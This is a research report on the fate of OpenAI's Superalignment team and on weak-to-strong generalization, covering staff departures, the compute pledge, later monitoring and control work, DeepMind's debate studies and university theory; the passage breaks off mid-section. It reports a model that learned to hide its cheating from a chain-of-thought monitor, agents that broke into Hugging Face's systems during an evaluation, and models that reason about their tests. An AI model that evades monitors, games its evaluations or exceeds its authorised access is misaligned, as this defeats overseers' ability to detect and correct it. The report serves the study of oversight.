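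Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. Leike followed with a post that began "I resigned", which Fortune (2024) dates to the same day and other reports to early on 15 May. On 17 May he gave his reasons, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities, that safety had taken second place to products, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In a much warmer farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

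Friendly farewells from this period are weak evidence of what departing employees thought of OpenAI. According to Kahn, the company's exit agreements forbade them from criticising it, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's equity, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had turned down equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign.

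OpenAI dissolved the team in the same week. Bloomberg reported on 17 May that the company would fold it into broader research efforts. Kahn reports that OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them within the company. Some were able to continue similar projects on other teams, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied jointly to Leike, thanking him and saying that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn took their posts to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Weak-to-strong research falls between the two, because its experiments are empirical and use existing models but are meant to prepare for models that do not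 exist yet. A company concentrating on its next release therefore has little immediate reason to fund them.

By the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI former safety leader Jan Leike joins rival AI startup Anthropic* quotes his announcement that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

### What became of the compute

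On 21 May 2024, four days after the news of the dissolution, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team received far less, through an ordinary compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests, even though its total use was far below 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

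The wording of the pledge makes it hard to say exactly what OpenAI owed. One source told Kahn that the company never gave the team a clear way of calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. Suppose that the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year. The three readings would then give the team these amounts:

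| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% at first, the rest in the fourth year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get four times as much over the whole period as under any of the others, and ten times as much in the first year as under the last one.

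The pledge was also based on the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised share would shrink as the company grew. If capacity doubled every year, an amount equal to 20% of the total in the first year would be only 2.5% in the fourth. OpenAI also promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, a problem it expected many teams to work on, so it could have counted work done outside the Superalignment team toward the pledge.

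On the last reading in the table, OpenAI had not strictly broken its promise by May 2024, because most of the compute was not yet due. This defence is weak because it does not explain why the company kept refusing requests from a team that was using so little. A promise that let OpenAI provide almost no compute for three years could also hardly protect research from more urgent projects. Aschenbrenner told Patel on the record that OpenAI had decided not to keep the commitment. He thought people could reasonably disagree about the right amount of compute, but objected that OpenAI had made a public promise, used it to recruit staff and then abandoned it.

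Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, but there is a fair amount of it, and Leike's public complaint about compute is consistent with it. Aschenbrenner's interview may not be independent confirmation, since he could have been one of Kahn's sources.

Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute became worse after the November board crisis, whereas one said the team had lacked compute from the start. By either account, OpenAI's dedicated investment in superalignment was already falling short before Sutskever and Leike left. Several sources also said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments over compute.

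It is less clear how much the compute shortage held back weak-to-strong research in particular. One source said that it blocked the team's more ambitious ideas but did not specify which. In his December talk, Burns had presented the topic as not needing a huge amount of compute, so small experiments could probably have continued. A shortage would do more harm to the compute-intensive items on the paper's list of open problems, such as training a full assistant against a weakly supervised reward model.

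### Staff losses and the paper's twelve authors

By August 2024, departures had spread beyond the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described people as "individually giving up".

This count comes from one former employee, who made it four months after he left. It covers a wider group than the Superalignment team, and who is included depends on whose work he considered AGI safety. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but did not confirm or dispute the numbers.

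Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was suitable to publish. If he is right, any fall in OpenAI's published safety research after 2024 would be larger than the fall in the research itself.

The table covers the paper's twelve authors, as Burns lists them on his website. "Not checked" marks missing information and does not imply that someone stayed at OpenAI or stopped working on the subject. This report also did not check whether any of the twelve published on weak-to-strong generalization again.

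| Author | Departure from OpenAI | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Left by August 2024 | Anthropic, from December 2024 |
| Pavel Izmailov | Dismissed in April 2024 | Not checked |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left by August 2024 | Not checked |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dismissed in April 2024 | Started a hedge fund |
| Jan Leike | Resigned in May 2024 | Anthropic, from May 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left in May 2024 | Not checked |
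| Jeff Wu | Left by August 2024 | Not checked |
| Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar | Not checked | Not checked |

Goldman's article reports that Burns, Kirchner and Wu left but gives no exact dates. Burns's website lists ten of the paper's twelve authors as primary contributors, all except Leike and Sutskever. Five of those ten had left by late August 2024, including the paper's first three authors. OpenAI therefore lost much of the group that had run the experiments, as well as its two leaders.

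Aschenbrenner moved furthest from the subject. Two months after his dismissal, he published a widely read essay on the future of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he turned it into his fund's investment thesis.

Burns later moved to Anthropic. Weslan Hansen, a reporter for the technology publication MeriTalk, takes the date of the move from Burns's LinkedIn profile. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Burns to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates the most advanced AI models, then gave the post to Chris Fall. Hansen cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a legal dispute. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department simply chose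 someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding.

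## OpenAI and other labs after the dissolution

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new study of weak-to-strong generalization since it dissolved the Superalignment team, though the public record is too incomplete to rule one out. By late 2026 its alignment work consisted mostly of testing and monitoring the models it was about to use or release. Some of this work uses weaker models to check stronger ones, but OpenAI avoids training on much of what the weaker models report. Google DeepMind studied weak judges directly in 2024, also without training on their verdicts.

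### What OpenAI went on publishing

Besides the ICML version of the weak-to-strong paper, some of the team's other work came out after it was dissolved. In late June 2024, OpenAI released *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model trained to critique code so that human reviewers would miss fewer mistakes. Leike, who had already left OpenAI, is a co-author.

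*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) followed in July. The researchers trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check. They also trained it to write convincing but wrong solutions, and trained the smaller model to tell the two apart. The method is a form of scalable oversight because it makes the strong model's work easier to judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups the method with debate and discusses weak-to-strong training separately.

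Later work on weak supervision is harder to find. A web search and a news search for OpenAI research on weak-to-strong generalization found only the December 2023 announcement by Burns and colleagues. The subject did not appear in seven entries on OpenAI's research list in April 2026, the nine latest entries on that list on 1 December, or the two posts featured on its alignment blog in late November. These 18 entries are a small sample, however. A paper from early 2025 would have been too old to appear among them, and OpenAI may have done work that it never published.

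At least two of the 2023 authors moved on to a related problem at OpenAI. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao contributed to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which GPT-4o checked the written reasoning of a stronger model for signs of cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o detected the cheating well. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for reasoning that GPT-4o flagged, it eventually learned to keep cheating without stating its intention.

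That result matters for weak-to-strong generalization, even though the paper belongs to a different line of research. The student models in 2023 sometimes copied their supervisors' mistakes. In this paper, the stronger model learned to exploit what its supervisor could not see, which is arguably worse because the supervisor's reports become more favorable as the training goes wrong.

### Who was in charge

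John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over its alignment research after Leike resigned. Schulman left for Anthropic himself in August 2024. OpenAI has reorganised the work since then, most visibly in the summer of 2026.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, according to a Wired report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganisation as the latest in a long line of departures and disbanded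 teams.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks from new models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Chen's argument has some merit, since a safety team without influence over launches can do little about a dangerous model. The Superalignment team's trouble getting compute showed the risk of working apart from the main business. Closer integration has a drawback for research like weak-to-strong generalization, though, because staff responsible for the next release will naturally work on the failures they expect in that release.

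OpenAI still has researchers who work on alignment full time. In December 2025 it opened an alignment blog, which a member of its Alignment team introduced in *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*. In the first post, *Hello World*, OpenAI describes the blog as a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. It also says that it has dedicated alignment and safety research teams and that many other teams share the work, but the post doesn't give the number of people involved.

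Two of the blog's projects show its range. In one, OpenAI measured how consistently its models follow the Model Spec, the company's public document on how they should behave. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the other, OpenAI collected scoring guides from members of the public to see where people disagree about good answers. Unlike weak-to-strong research, both projects assume that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it.

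### Testing, monitoring and safety cases in late 2026

Much of OpenAI's recent safety work responds to incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The same month, OpenAI found that during a security evaluation its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

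OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three kinds of measurement. The first is a fixed set of tests for known problems, such as agents bypassing an explicit prohibition, hiding obstacles from the user or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. The second is observation of models in training and in real use. The third uses AI agents to try to provoke bad behaviour.

A well-known weakness of fixed tests is that a model may recognise them. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about what an evaluation tests for. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although such models might be expected to behave better when tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

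Monitoring has grown the most since the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

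OpenAI also tries to limit the damage when a model misbehaves anyway. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment. It says frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the isolated systems. A model must pass one safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before outside release.

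The reviews draw on safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They come closest to the Superalignment team's original promise to produce evidence that would convince other researchers. OpenAI concedes that its safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an "aspirational north star" in training guidelines quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

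Outsiders have started to check some of this evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI behaviour or the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

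In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

### How much of this is supervision by a weaker party

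The table sorts the main parts of OpenAI's effort by who does the checking and what happens to the result.

| Part of the work | Who or what checks the model | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on written principles | Usually another AI | Rewards or penalises the model |
| Fixed tests | Criteria set in advance | Compares models and catches regressions |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | AI monitors | Raises alerts and informs research |
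| Monitoring of internal activity | Classifiers, then automated investigators | Raises alerts and can pause a run |
| Attempts to provoke bad behaviour | AI agents | Uncovers new failures |
| Outside assessments | Staff of four organisations | Supports or challenges the safety case |

Only the method in the first row works like the 2023 experiments, in that a model learns from another party's judgments. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, describes this method in his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He says that an AI usually compares the model's actions with a specification or set of principles, and that the model receives rewards accordingly. He doesn't say how capable the grader is compared with the model in training, and if they are about equal, this isn't weak supervision.

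OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an older, undated document written when the reasoning model o1 was recent, suggests that the company would prefer to avoid weak supervision where it can. Among its ways to turn extra compute into better alignment, it lists maintaining "a favorable balance" between the strength of the training signal, such as a reward model, and that of the model being trained. This is sensible while strong graders are available, and weak-to-strong research studies what to do once they no longer are.

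OpenAI does rely on weaker supervisors, but mainly to detect problems. A classifier that monitors a model's internal activity is normally far simpler than the model itself, and in 2025 OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of a stronger model.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep monitoring separate from the training reward. Pachocki calls monitoring of the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its training generalizes. The idea is that a model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions in its reasoning if training rewards only the results. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, automated graders likewise should not see that reasoning. If a weak monitor's verdicts affected the reward, the model could learn to satisfy the monitor, as happened in the 2025 experiment. The separation isn't complete, because OpenAI also uses signs of misalignment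 to decide whether to continue or change a training run. What a monitor misses could therefore still influence which models the company ends up with.

Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning is already diminishing. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and some of those messages have to be supervised during training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing down any reasoning. He hopes to combine this monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. If these methods fail, OpenAI will find it harder to tell whether its training worked, and it will become more urgent to know how far a strong model can be trusted after imperfect supervision.

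Pachocki also describes generalization as the fundamental challenge of alignment, but his concern differs slightly from that of Burns and colleagues, who mostly asked what a student learns from labels that are partly wrong. He worries about correct lessons that do not carry over to new situations. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits on what they were supposed to do. The 2023 paper comes closest to this concern in its experiment with correct labels for easy examples only.

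The Superalignment team's plan to automate alignment research has survived more clearly than its weak-to-strong research. Pachocki's first priority for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher that would work on alignment with people still involved. He does not mention weak-to-strong training as a way to make such a system trustworthy.

A fair amount of OpenAI's 2026 work involves a weaker party checking a stronger one, but very little of the published part tests what a strong model learns from a weak supervisor's mistakes. OpenAI could test this directly, at low cost by its standards, by training the same model with progressively weaker graders and seeing how its behaviour changed on tasks where people know the right answers.

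### Google DeepMind's weak judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the judge's role, using language models both as the strong AI systems and as stand-ins for the human judge. The judge was always weaker than the models it judged. The tasks involved mathematics, coding, logic, images and reading. In the reading tasks, only the strong models could see the text.

They compared debate between two copies of a strong model with two other arrangements. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. In direct question-answering, the judge decides alone.

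Debate gave more accurate judgements than consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. This is a fairly low bar, because a judge who simply believes a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time will be right only half the time. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is correct in 90% of cases, the same judge will be right 90% of the time but will accept the wrong answer in the other 10%.

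Kenton and colleagues also tested this second version, which is more like asking a real AI system for advice. The judge accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Compared with a judge working alone, debate helped on the reading tasks, where the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate.

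The mixed results are more relevant to superhuman AI, because a person supervising such a system might have all the same documents and still not be clever enough to follow the argument.

The DeepMind study measured the judge's accuracy, while the 2023 experiments measured the student's. The debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts, so the study did not test weak-to-strong generalization. A judge who is right 70% of the time would be a mediocre result in the DeepMind study, but a strong student trained on labels of that quality might reach 85%. A judge might also reach 85% with the help of a debate while the strong model learned nothing from it.

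The two methods could still work in sequence, as Leike proposed in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, also notes that a weaker system that can accurately judge a stronger one could give feedback that improves the stronger system. But the judge's remaining mistakes may be the ones a persuasive debater can cause at will. Those mistakes would probably follow a pattern, making them harder for a student to correct.

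DeepMind researchers have continued to work on the theory of debate. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who worked on the 2024 study, co-wrote *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which addresses the problem of a debater winning with an argument too complicated for anyone to find its flaw. Elsewhere, Engels and colleagues (2025) have studied how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap between the overseer and the model. The scaling curves in the weak-to-strong paper show a similar relationship for training rather than judging.

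### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with a safe superintelligent system as its only intended product. Weak supervision seems central to that aim, but no work on it by the company is publicly known. This is weak evidence about what its researchers are doing, because a company with no product on the market has no users to inform and no model releases to document.

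### Public commitments compared with 2023

OpenAI's 2023 pledge was unusual because it made numerical commitments to work on a specific problem. The table compares it with the company's more recent statements.

| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | A named team with two senior leaders | Dedicated alignment and safety teams, within a combined research and safety organisation |
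| Compute | 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, over four years | No comparable share announced; monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference it covers |
| Grants | $10 million for superalignment research, with Eric Schmidt | $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent alignment research |
| Goal | Solve the core technical problems in four years | Build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it |

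The two 20% figures are unrelated. The recent one, which Help Net Security reports, is the extra compute needed to monitor models while they run. If the monitored activity used 30% of a company's compute, monitoring it would use another 6%. That might be a lot of compute in absolute terms, and the monitoring may well prevent accidents, but none of that compute goes to experiments on weak supervision.

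The grants are closer in size, though the newer sum isn't reserved for weak-to-strong generalization either. OpenAI's sacrifices in other areas are also harder to compare. It has delayed its own training runs and opened its systems to assessors, neither of which it had promised in 2023.

Google DeepMind's published commitments are mostly about procedure. For example, when one of its models reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither DeepMind nor Safe Superintelligence is known to have promised a fixed share of its compute to supervising stronger models. A company might reasonably hesitate to name a figure after OpenAI's experience, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether its spending on the problem is rising or falling.

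## University research on why weak-to-strong generalization happens

University researchers took up the subject within months of the 2023 paper, and many tried to explain the effect mathematically. Their theories explain much about when a student can beat its supervisor, but none of the main ones predicts PGR for a real language model before someone has trained it.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 papers on the subject that followed the 2023 work, 16 of them at least partly theoretical. This is a more cautious measure of the response than a citation count, which would include papers on other subjects that cite the 2023 work in passing. The bibliography dates nine of the 30 papers to 2024, 20 to 2025 and one to 2026. The total is a minimum, because the review is selective and came out in May 2026. The jump from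 2024 to 2025 looks steeper than it was, because some of the papers dated 2025 had already circulated as preprints.

The main theoretical works, by date, are:

- **2024:** Three groups published separate theories. Charikar and colleagues worked at Stanford and Microsoft Research. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, represented MIT and Northwestern. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, came from the University of Michigan, IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.
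- **2025:** Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the Stanford result. Other papers covered random-feature networks, intrinsic dimension and the limits of label refinement.
- **2026:** Liu, Dong and Lei studied spurious correlations. In May, Yao and Wang's group, based mainly at Renmin University of China, published its paper on pretraining, and Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from the University of Tokyo and RIKEN, published one on feature elicitation.

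Somerstep and colleagues thank two US government funders and OpenAI, but do not say whether OpenAI's gift came from the 2024 grants programme. Charikar and colleagues credit Simons Investigator Awards, and Awano and Suzuki credit public funders in Japan and Singapore, so at least some of this work was done without OpenAI's money.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar and colleagues study regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. They measure the distance between two functions by the average squared difference between their predictions:

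d(f, g) = average over inputs x of (f(x) − g(x))²

Let t be the true function, w the supervisor and s the student. Then d(w, t) is the supervisor's error and d(s, t) is the student's. The remaining distance, d(s, w), is the misfit: how far the student ends up from the labels it trained on. The theorem relates the three:

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

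The theorem needs three assumptions. The set V of functions the student can learn must be convex, which means any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. The true function must lie in V, and training must find the function in V closest to the supervisor.

In the simplest case, V is like a flat floor, with the truth at a point on it and the supervisor at a point above it. Training puts the student directly below the supervisor, so the lines from the student to the other two points meet at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth equals the sum of the student's squared distances from the truth and from the supervisor. If the floor has edges, the student may land on one, and the angle can then be wider than 90 degrees. When it is, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth is greater than that sum, which is why the theorem has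 an inequality.

The proof follows the same picture:

1. Take a point on the straight line from the student to the truth, s + λ(t − s), with λ between 0 and 1. Because V is convex, the student could have learned this function too.
2. The student is the closest function in V to the supervisor, so this point cannot be closer. The average of (w − s − λ(t − s))² is therefore at least the average of (w − s)².
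3. Expanding the square, cancelling and dividing by λ gives λ · d(s, t) − 2 · average of (w − s)(t − s) ≥ 0. As λ shrinks to zero, the first term vanishes, so the average of (w − s)(t − s) cannot be positive. This is the algebraic form of an angle of at least 90 degrees.
4. The supervisor's error expands to d(s, w) + d(s, t) − 2 · average of (w − s)(t − s). The last part never lowers the total, so d(w, t) ≥ d(s, w) + d(s, t), which rearranges to the theorem.

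The misfit is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express. If V contains the supervisor's function, the student copies it exactly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

Anyone can measure the misfit without correct labels. If the assumptions hold, it gives a minimum for the student's improvement over the supervisor, even on a task nobody can grade. The misfit alone isn't enough to work out how good the student is, because that also depends on the supervisor's error. In the example, the ceiling model would have no error because the truth lies in V, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 0.30. The student closes at least 0.12 of that gap, so its PGR, measured in error instead of accuracy, is at least 0.4.

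Charikar and colleagues tested the result on artificial data with a two-layer supervisor and an eight-layer student, and the student's gain over the supervisor almost exactly equaled the misfit between them. Much of this match follows from geometry alone. They trained only the final linear layer of each model, and the set of linear functions is flat and has no boundary, so the inequality becomes an equality if the true function lies in that set.

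In a harder test on real data, the researchers had a 12-layer pretrained model learn three properties of molecules from two-layer supervisors of eight sizes. The simple theorem limits a student's error to its supervisor's error minus the misfit. On the lipophilicity data, these limits ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, but the students' actual errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, and every student exceeded its limit. On the solubility data, four of the eight limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Choosing the student with the lowest limit still identified the best student on two of the three datasets, although calculating the limits required the supervisors' true errors.

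A second theorem allows for a target slightly outside V and for limited training data, but adds error terms. If the best function in V has an error of 0.01, the extra term is on the order of its square root, 0.1, almost as large as the misfit in the example. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

The misfit measures the student's gain in accuracy only if the student has the better internal representation. When the researchers swapped the two models, it measured the student's loss instead. The same happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data to 250 examples for each of five tasks, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. A large misfit is therefore a sign of improvement only if there is some other reason to think the student's representation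 is better.

The convexity assumption is also a problem for language models, because it holds when fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer but not when it changes the whole network. In tests with three non-convex sets, the gain still followed the misfit, though there was no proof that it should. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theory to a wider family of loss functions that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also relaxed the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of k strong models, with an error term that vanishes as k grows. The usual experiment trains a single student, so this result applies to it only loosely.

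### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

Lang and colleagues explain why copying a supervisor's mistakes can hurt a student's performance even when the student is able to copy them. In their main example, the task is to separate positive from negative reviews, and the supervisor is much cruder than a language model. It labels a review positive if the review contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. It would therefore mislabel a review that calls a film an incredible waste of time.

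A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by relying on the same two words, but it then repeats every mistake in them and learns nothing about the unlabelled reviews. A student built on a pretrained representation of whole sentences gets right some examples that the supervisor got wrong, which the researchers call pseudolabel correction. It also does well on examples the supervisor never labelled, which they call coverage expansion.

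Earlier theory did not account for a student correcting its supervisor's errors or correctly classifying reviews the supervisor left unlabelled. In this example, one existing bound limits the student's error on labelled reviews to 4α(1 − α), where α is the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, the bound is 64%. The bound also counts every unlabelled review as an error, although guessing would get half of them right.

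The new bounds depend on which examples are neighbours. Neighbours might be paraphrases of each other, or texts that lie close together in the student's representation. The student must be robust, meaning that it usually gives neighbours the same answer. The data must also have a property called expansion, meaning that any sizeable group of wrongly labelled examples has many correctly labelled neighbours.

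Suppose 1,000 reviews are positive, but the supervisor has labelled 100 of them negative, and the expansion factor is 0.8. If the student copies 40 of the 100 mistakes, the neighbours of those 40 reviews must include more than 0.8 × 40% = 32% of the 900 correctly labelled reviews, or more than 288. A perfectly robust student would call those neighbours negative too. It would then match 40 wrong labels but contradict more than 288 correct ones, so training pushes it away from copying the mistakes.

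Real models are not perfectly robust, and earlier proofs of this kind required them to be nearly so. Lang and colleagues require robustness only on average. If a model gives different answers to a random example and a random neighbour 2% of the time, then for at least 90% of examples, no more than a fifth of the example's neighbours get a different answer from it. The theorems bound the student's true error on labelled and unlabelled examples in terms of this robustness, the strength of the expansion and the student's error on the weak labels. They assume that the supervisor is right more than half the time within each class.

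This may explain why student models in 2023 corrected random errors better than patterned ones. Random errors are scattered among correct labels. But if human reviewers approve every program with a certain subtle flaw, the nearest neighbours of a wrongly approved program are other wrongly approved programs, so the student can copy the mistake without contradicting the labels on similar programs.

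Lang and colleagues prove that researchers can in principle check for expansion with a finite sample. They also report evidence of expansion in real data, though they call their experiments limited in scope. The check has to separate correct from incorrect weak labels, so it would need some reliable labels, which a superhuman task might not have.

Expansion might fail when the training data contains spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany the right answer without being the reason for it, such as tidy formatting in correct code. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Liu, Dong and Lei examined whether weak-to-strong generalization happens under such correlations. Yao and colleagues list the paper among analyses of simplified Gaussian data. On the neighbourhood account, the answer should depend on the student's representation. A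 student that places untidy correct programs near tidy correct ones may avoid relying on tidiness as its supervisor does, while one that groups programs mainly by tidiness will probably learn the same shortcut.

### Selecting a concept the strong model already has

Somerstep and colleagues are more pessimistic about training directly on weak labels. They treat the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas, each with some initial weight. Aligning the model means moving all the weight to the right concept. The weak supervisor has the right concept but applies it badly.

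In their example, the aim is to make a model talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B answers in pirate style but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A good student model would learn the style but not the error.

In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear function of the input plus some noise, and a biased supervisor uses slightly wrong coefficients. Fine-tuning balances matching the weak labels against staying close to the original model, with a parameter η for the strength of the second goal. The researchers prove that the student's expected error is at least

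[1/(1 + η)]² × supervisor's squared bias + [η/(1 + η)]² × original model's squared bias

plus a further term that is never negative. With η at 0, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias. With η at 1, the minimum includes a quarter of each. More data doesn't remove it. The proposition doesn't show that a student can never beat its supervisor, since a quarter of the bias may be less than all of it. It shows that mixing two biased models does not recover the target.

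This result and the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues agree under the same assumptions, though they seem to conflict. Here the student can learn any linear function, and the supervisor's function is linear. With η at 0 and enough data, the student copies that function exactly, so the misfit is zero and the misfit theorem does not guarantee any gain either. The two theories differ over whether a strong student can represent its supervisor's mistakes, and a large language model can probably represent many of them.

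The proposed remedy is to have the strong model rewrite the labels before training:

1. Put some of the weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt.
2. Ask the strong model to answer the remaining questions in the same way.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on its own new answers.

With pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered in pirate style and named Paul Newman. By the theorem for this method, the influence of wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. For a biased supervisor, the rate depends on the square of the overlap between its version of the concept and the true one, so halving the overlap requires four times as many examples. The rest of the error shrinks with more rewritten answers. The proof assumes that the strong model already has the target concept and that it treats the prompt examples as independent, which the researchers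 admit is a strong assumption.

They tested the method on pirate talk, explanations by analogy and mathematics. For the pirate task, GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores on two question sets after it learned from Llama-2-7B.

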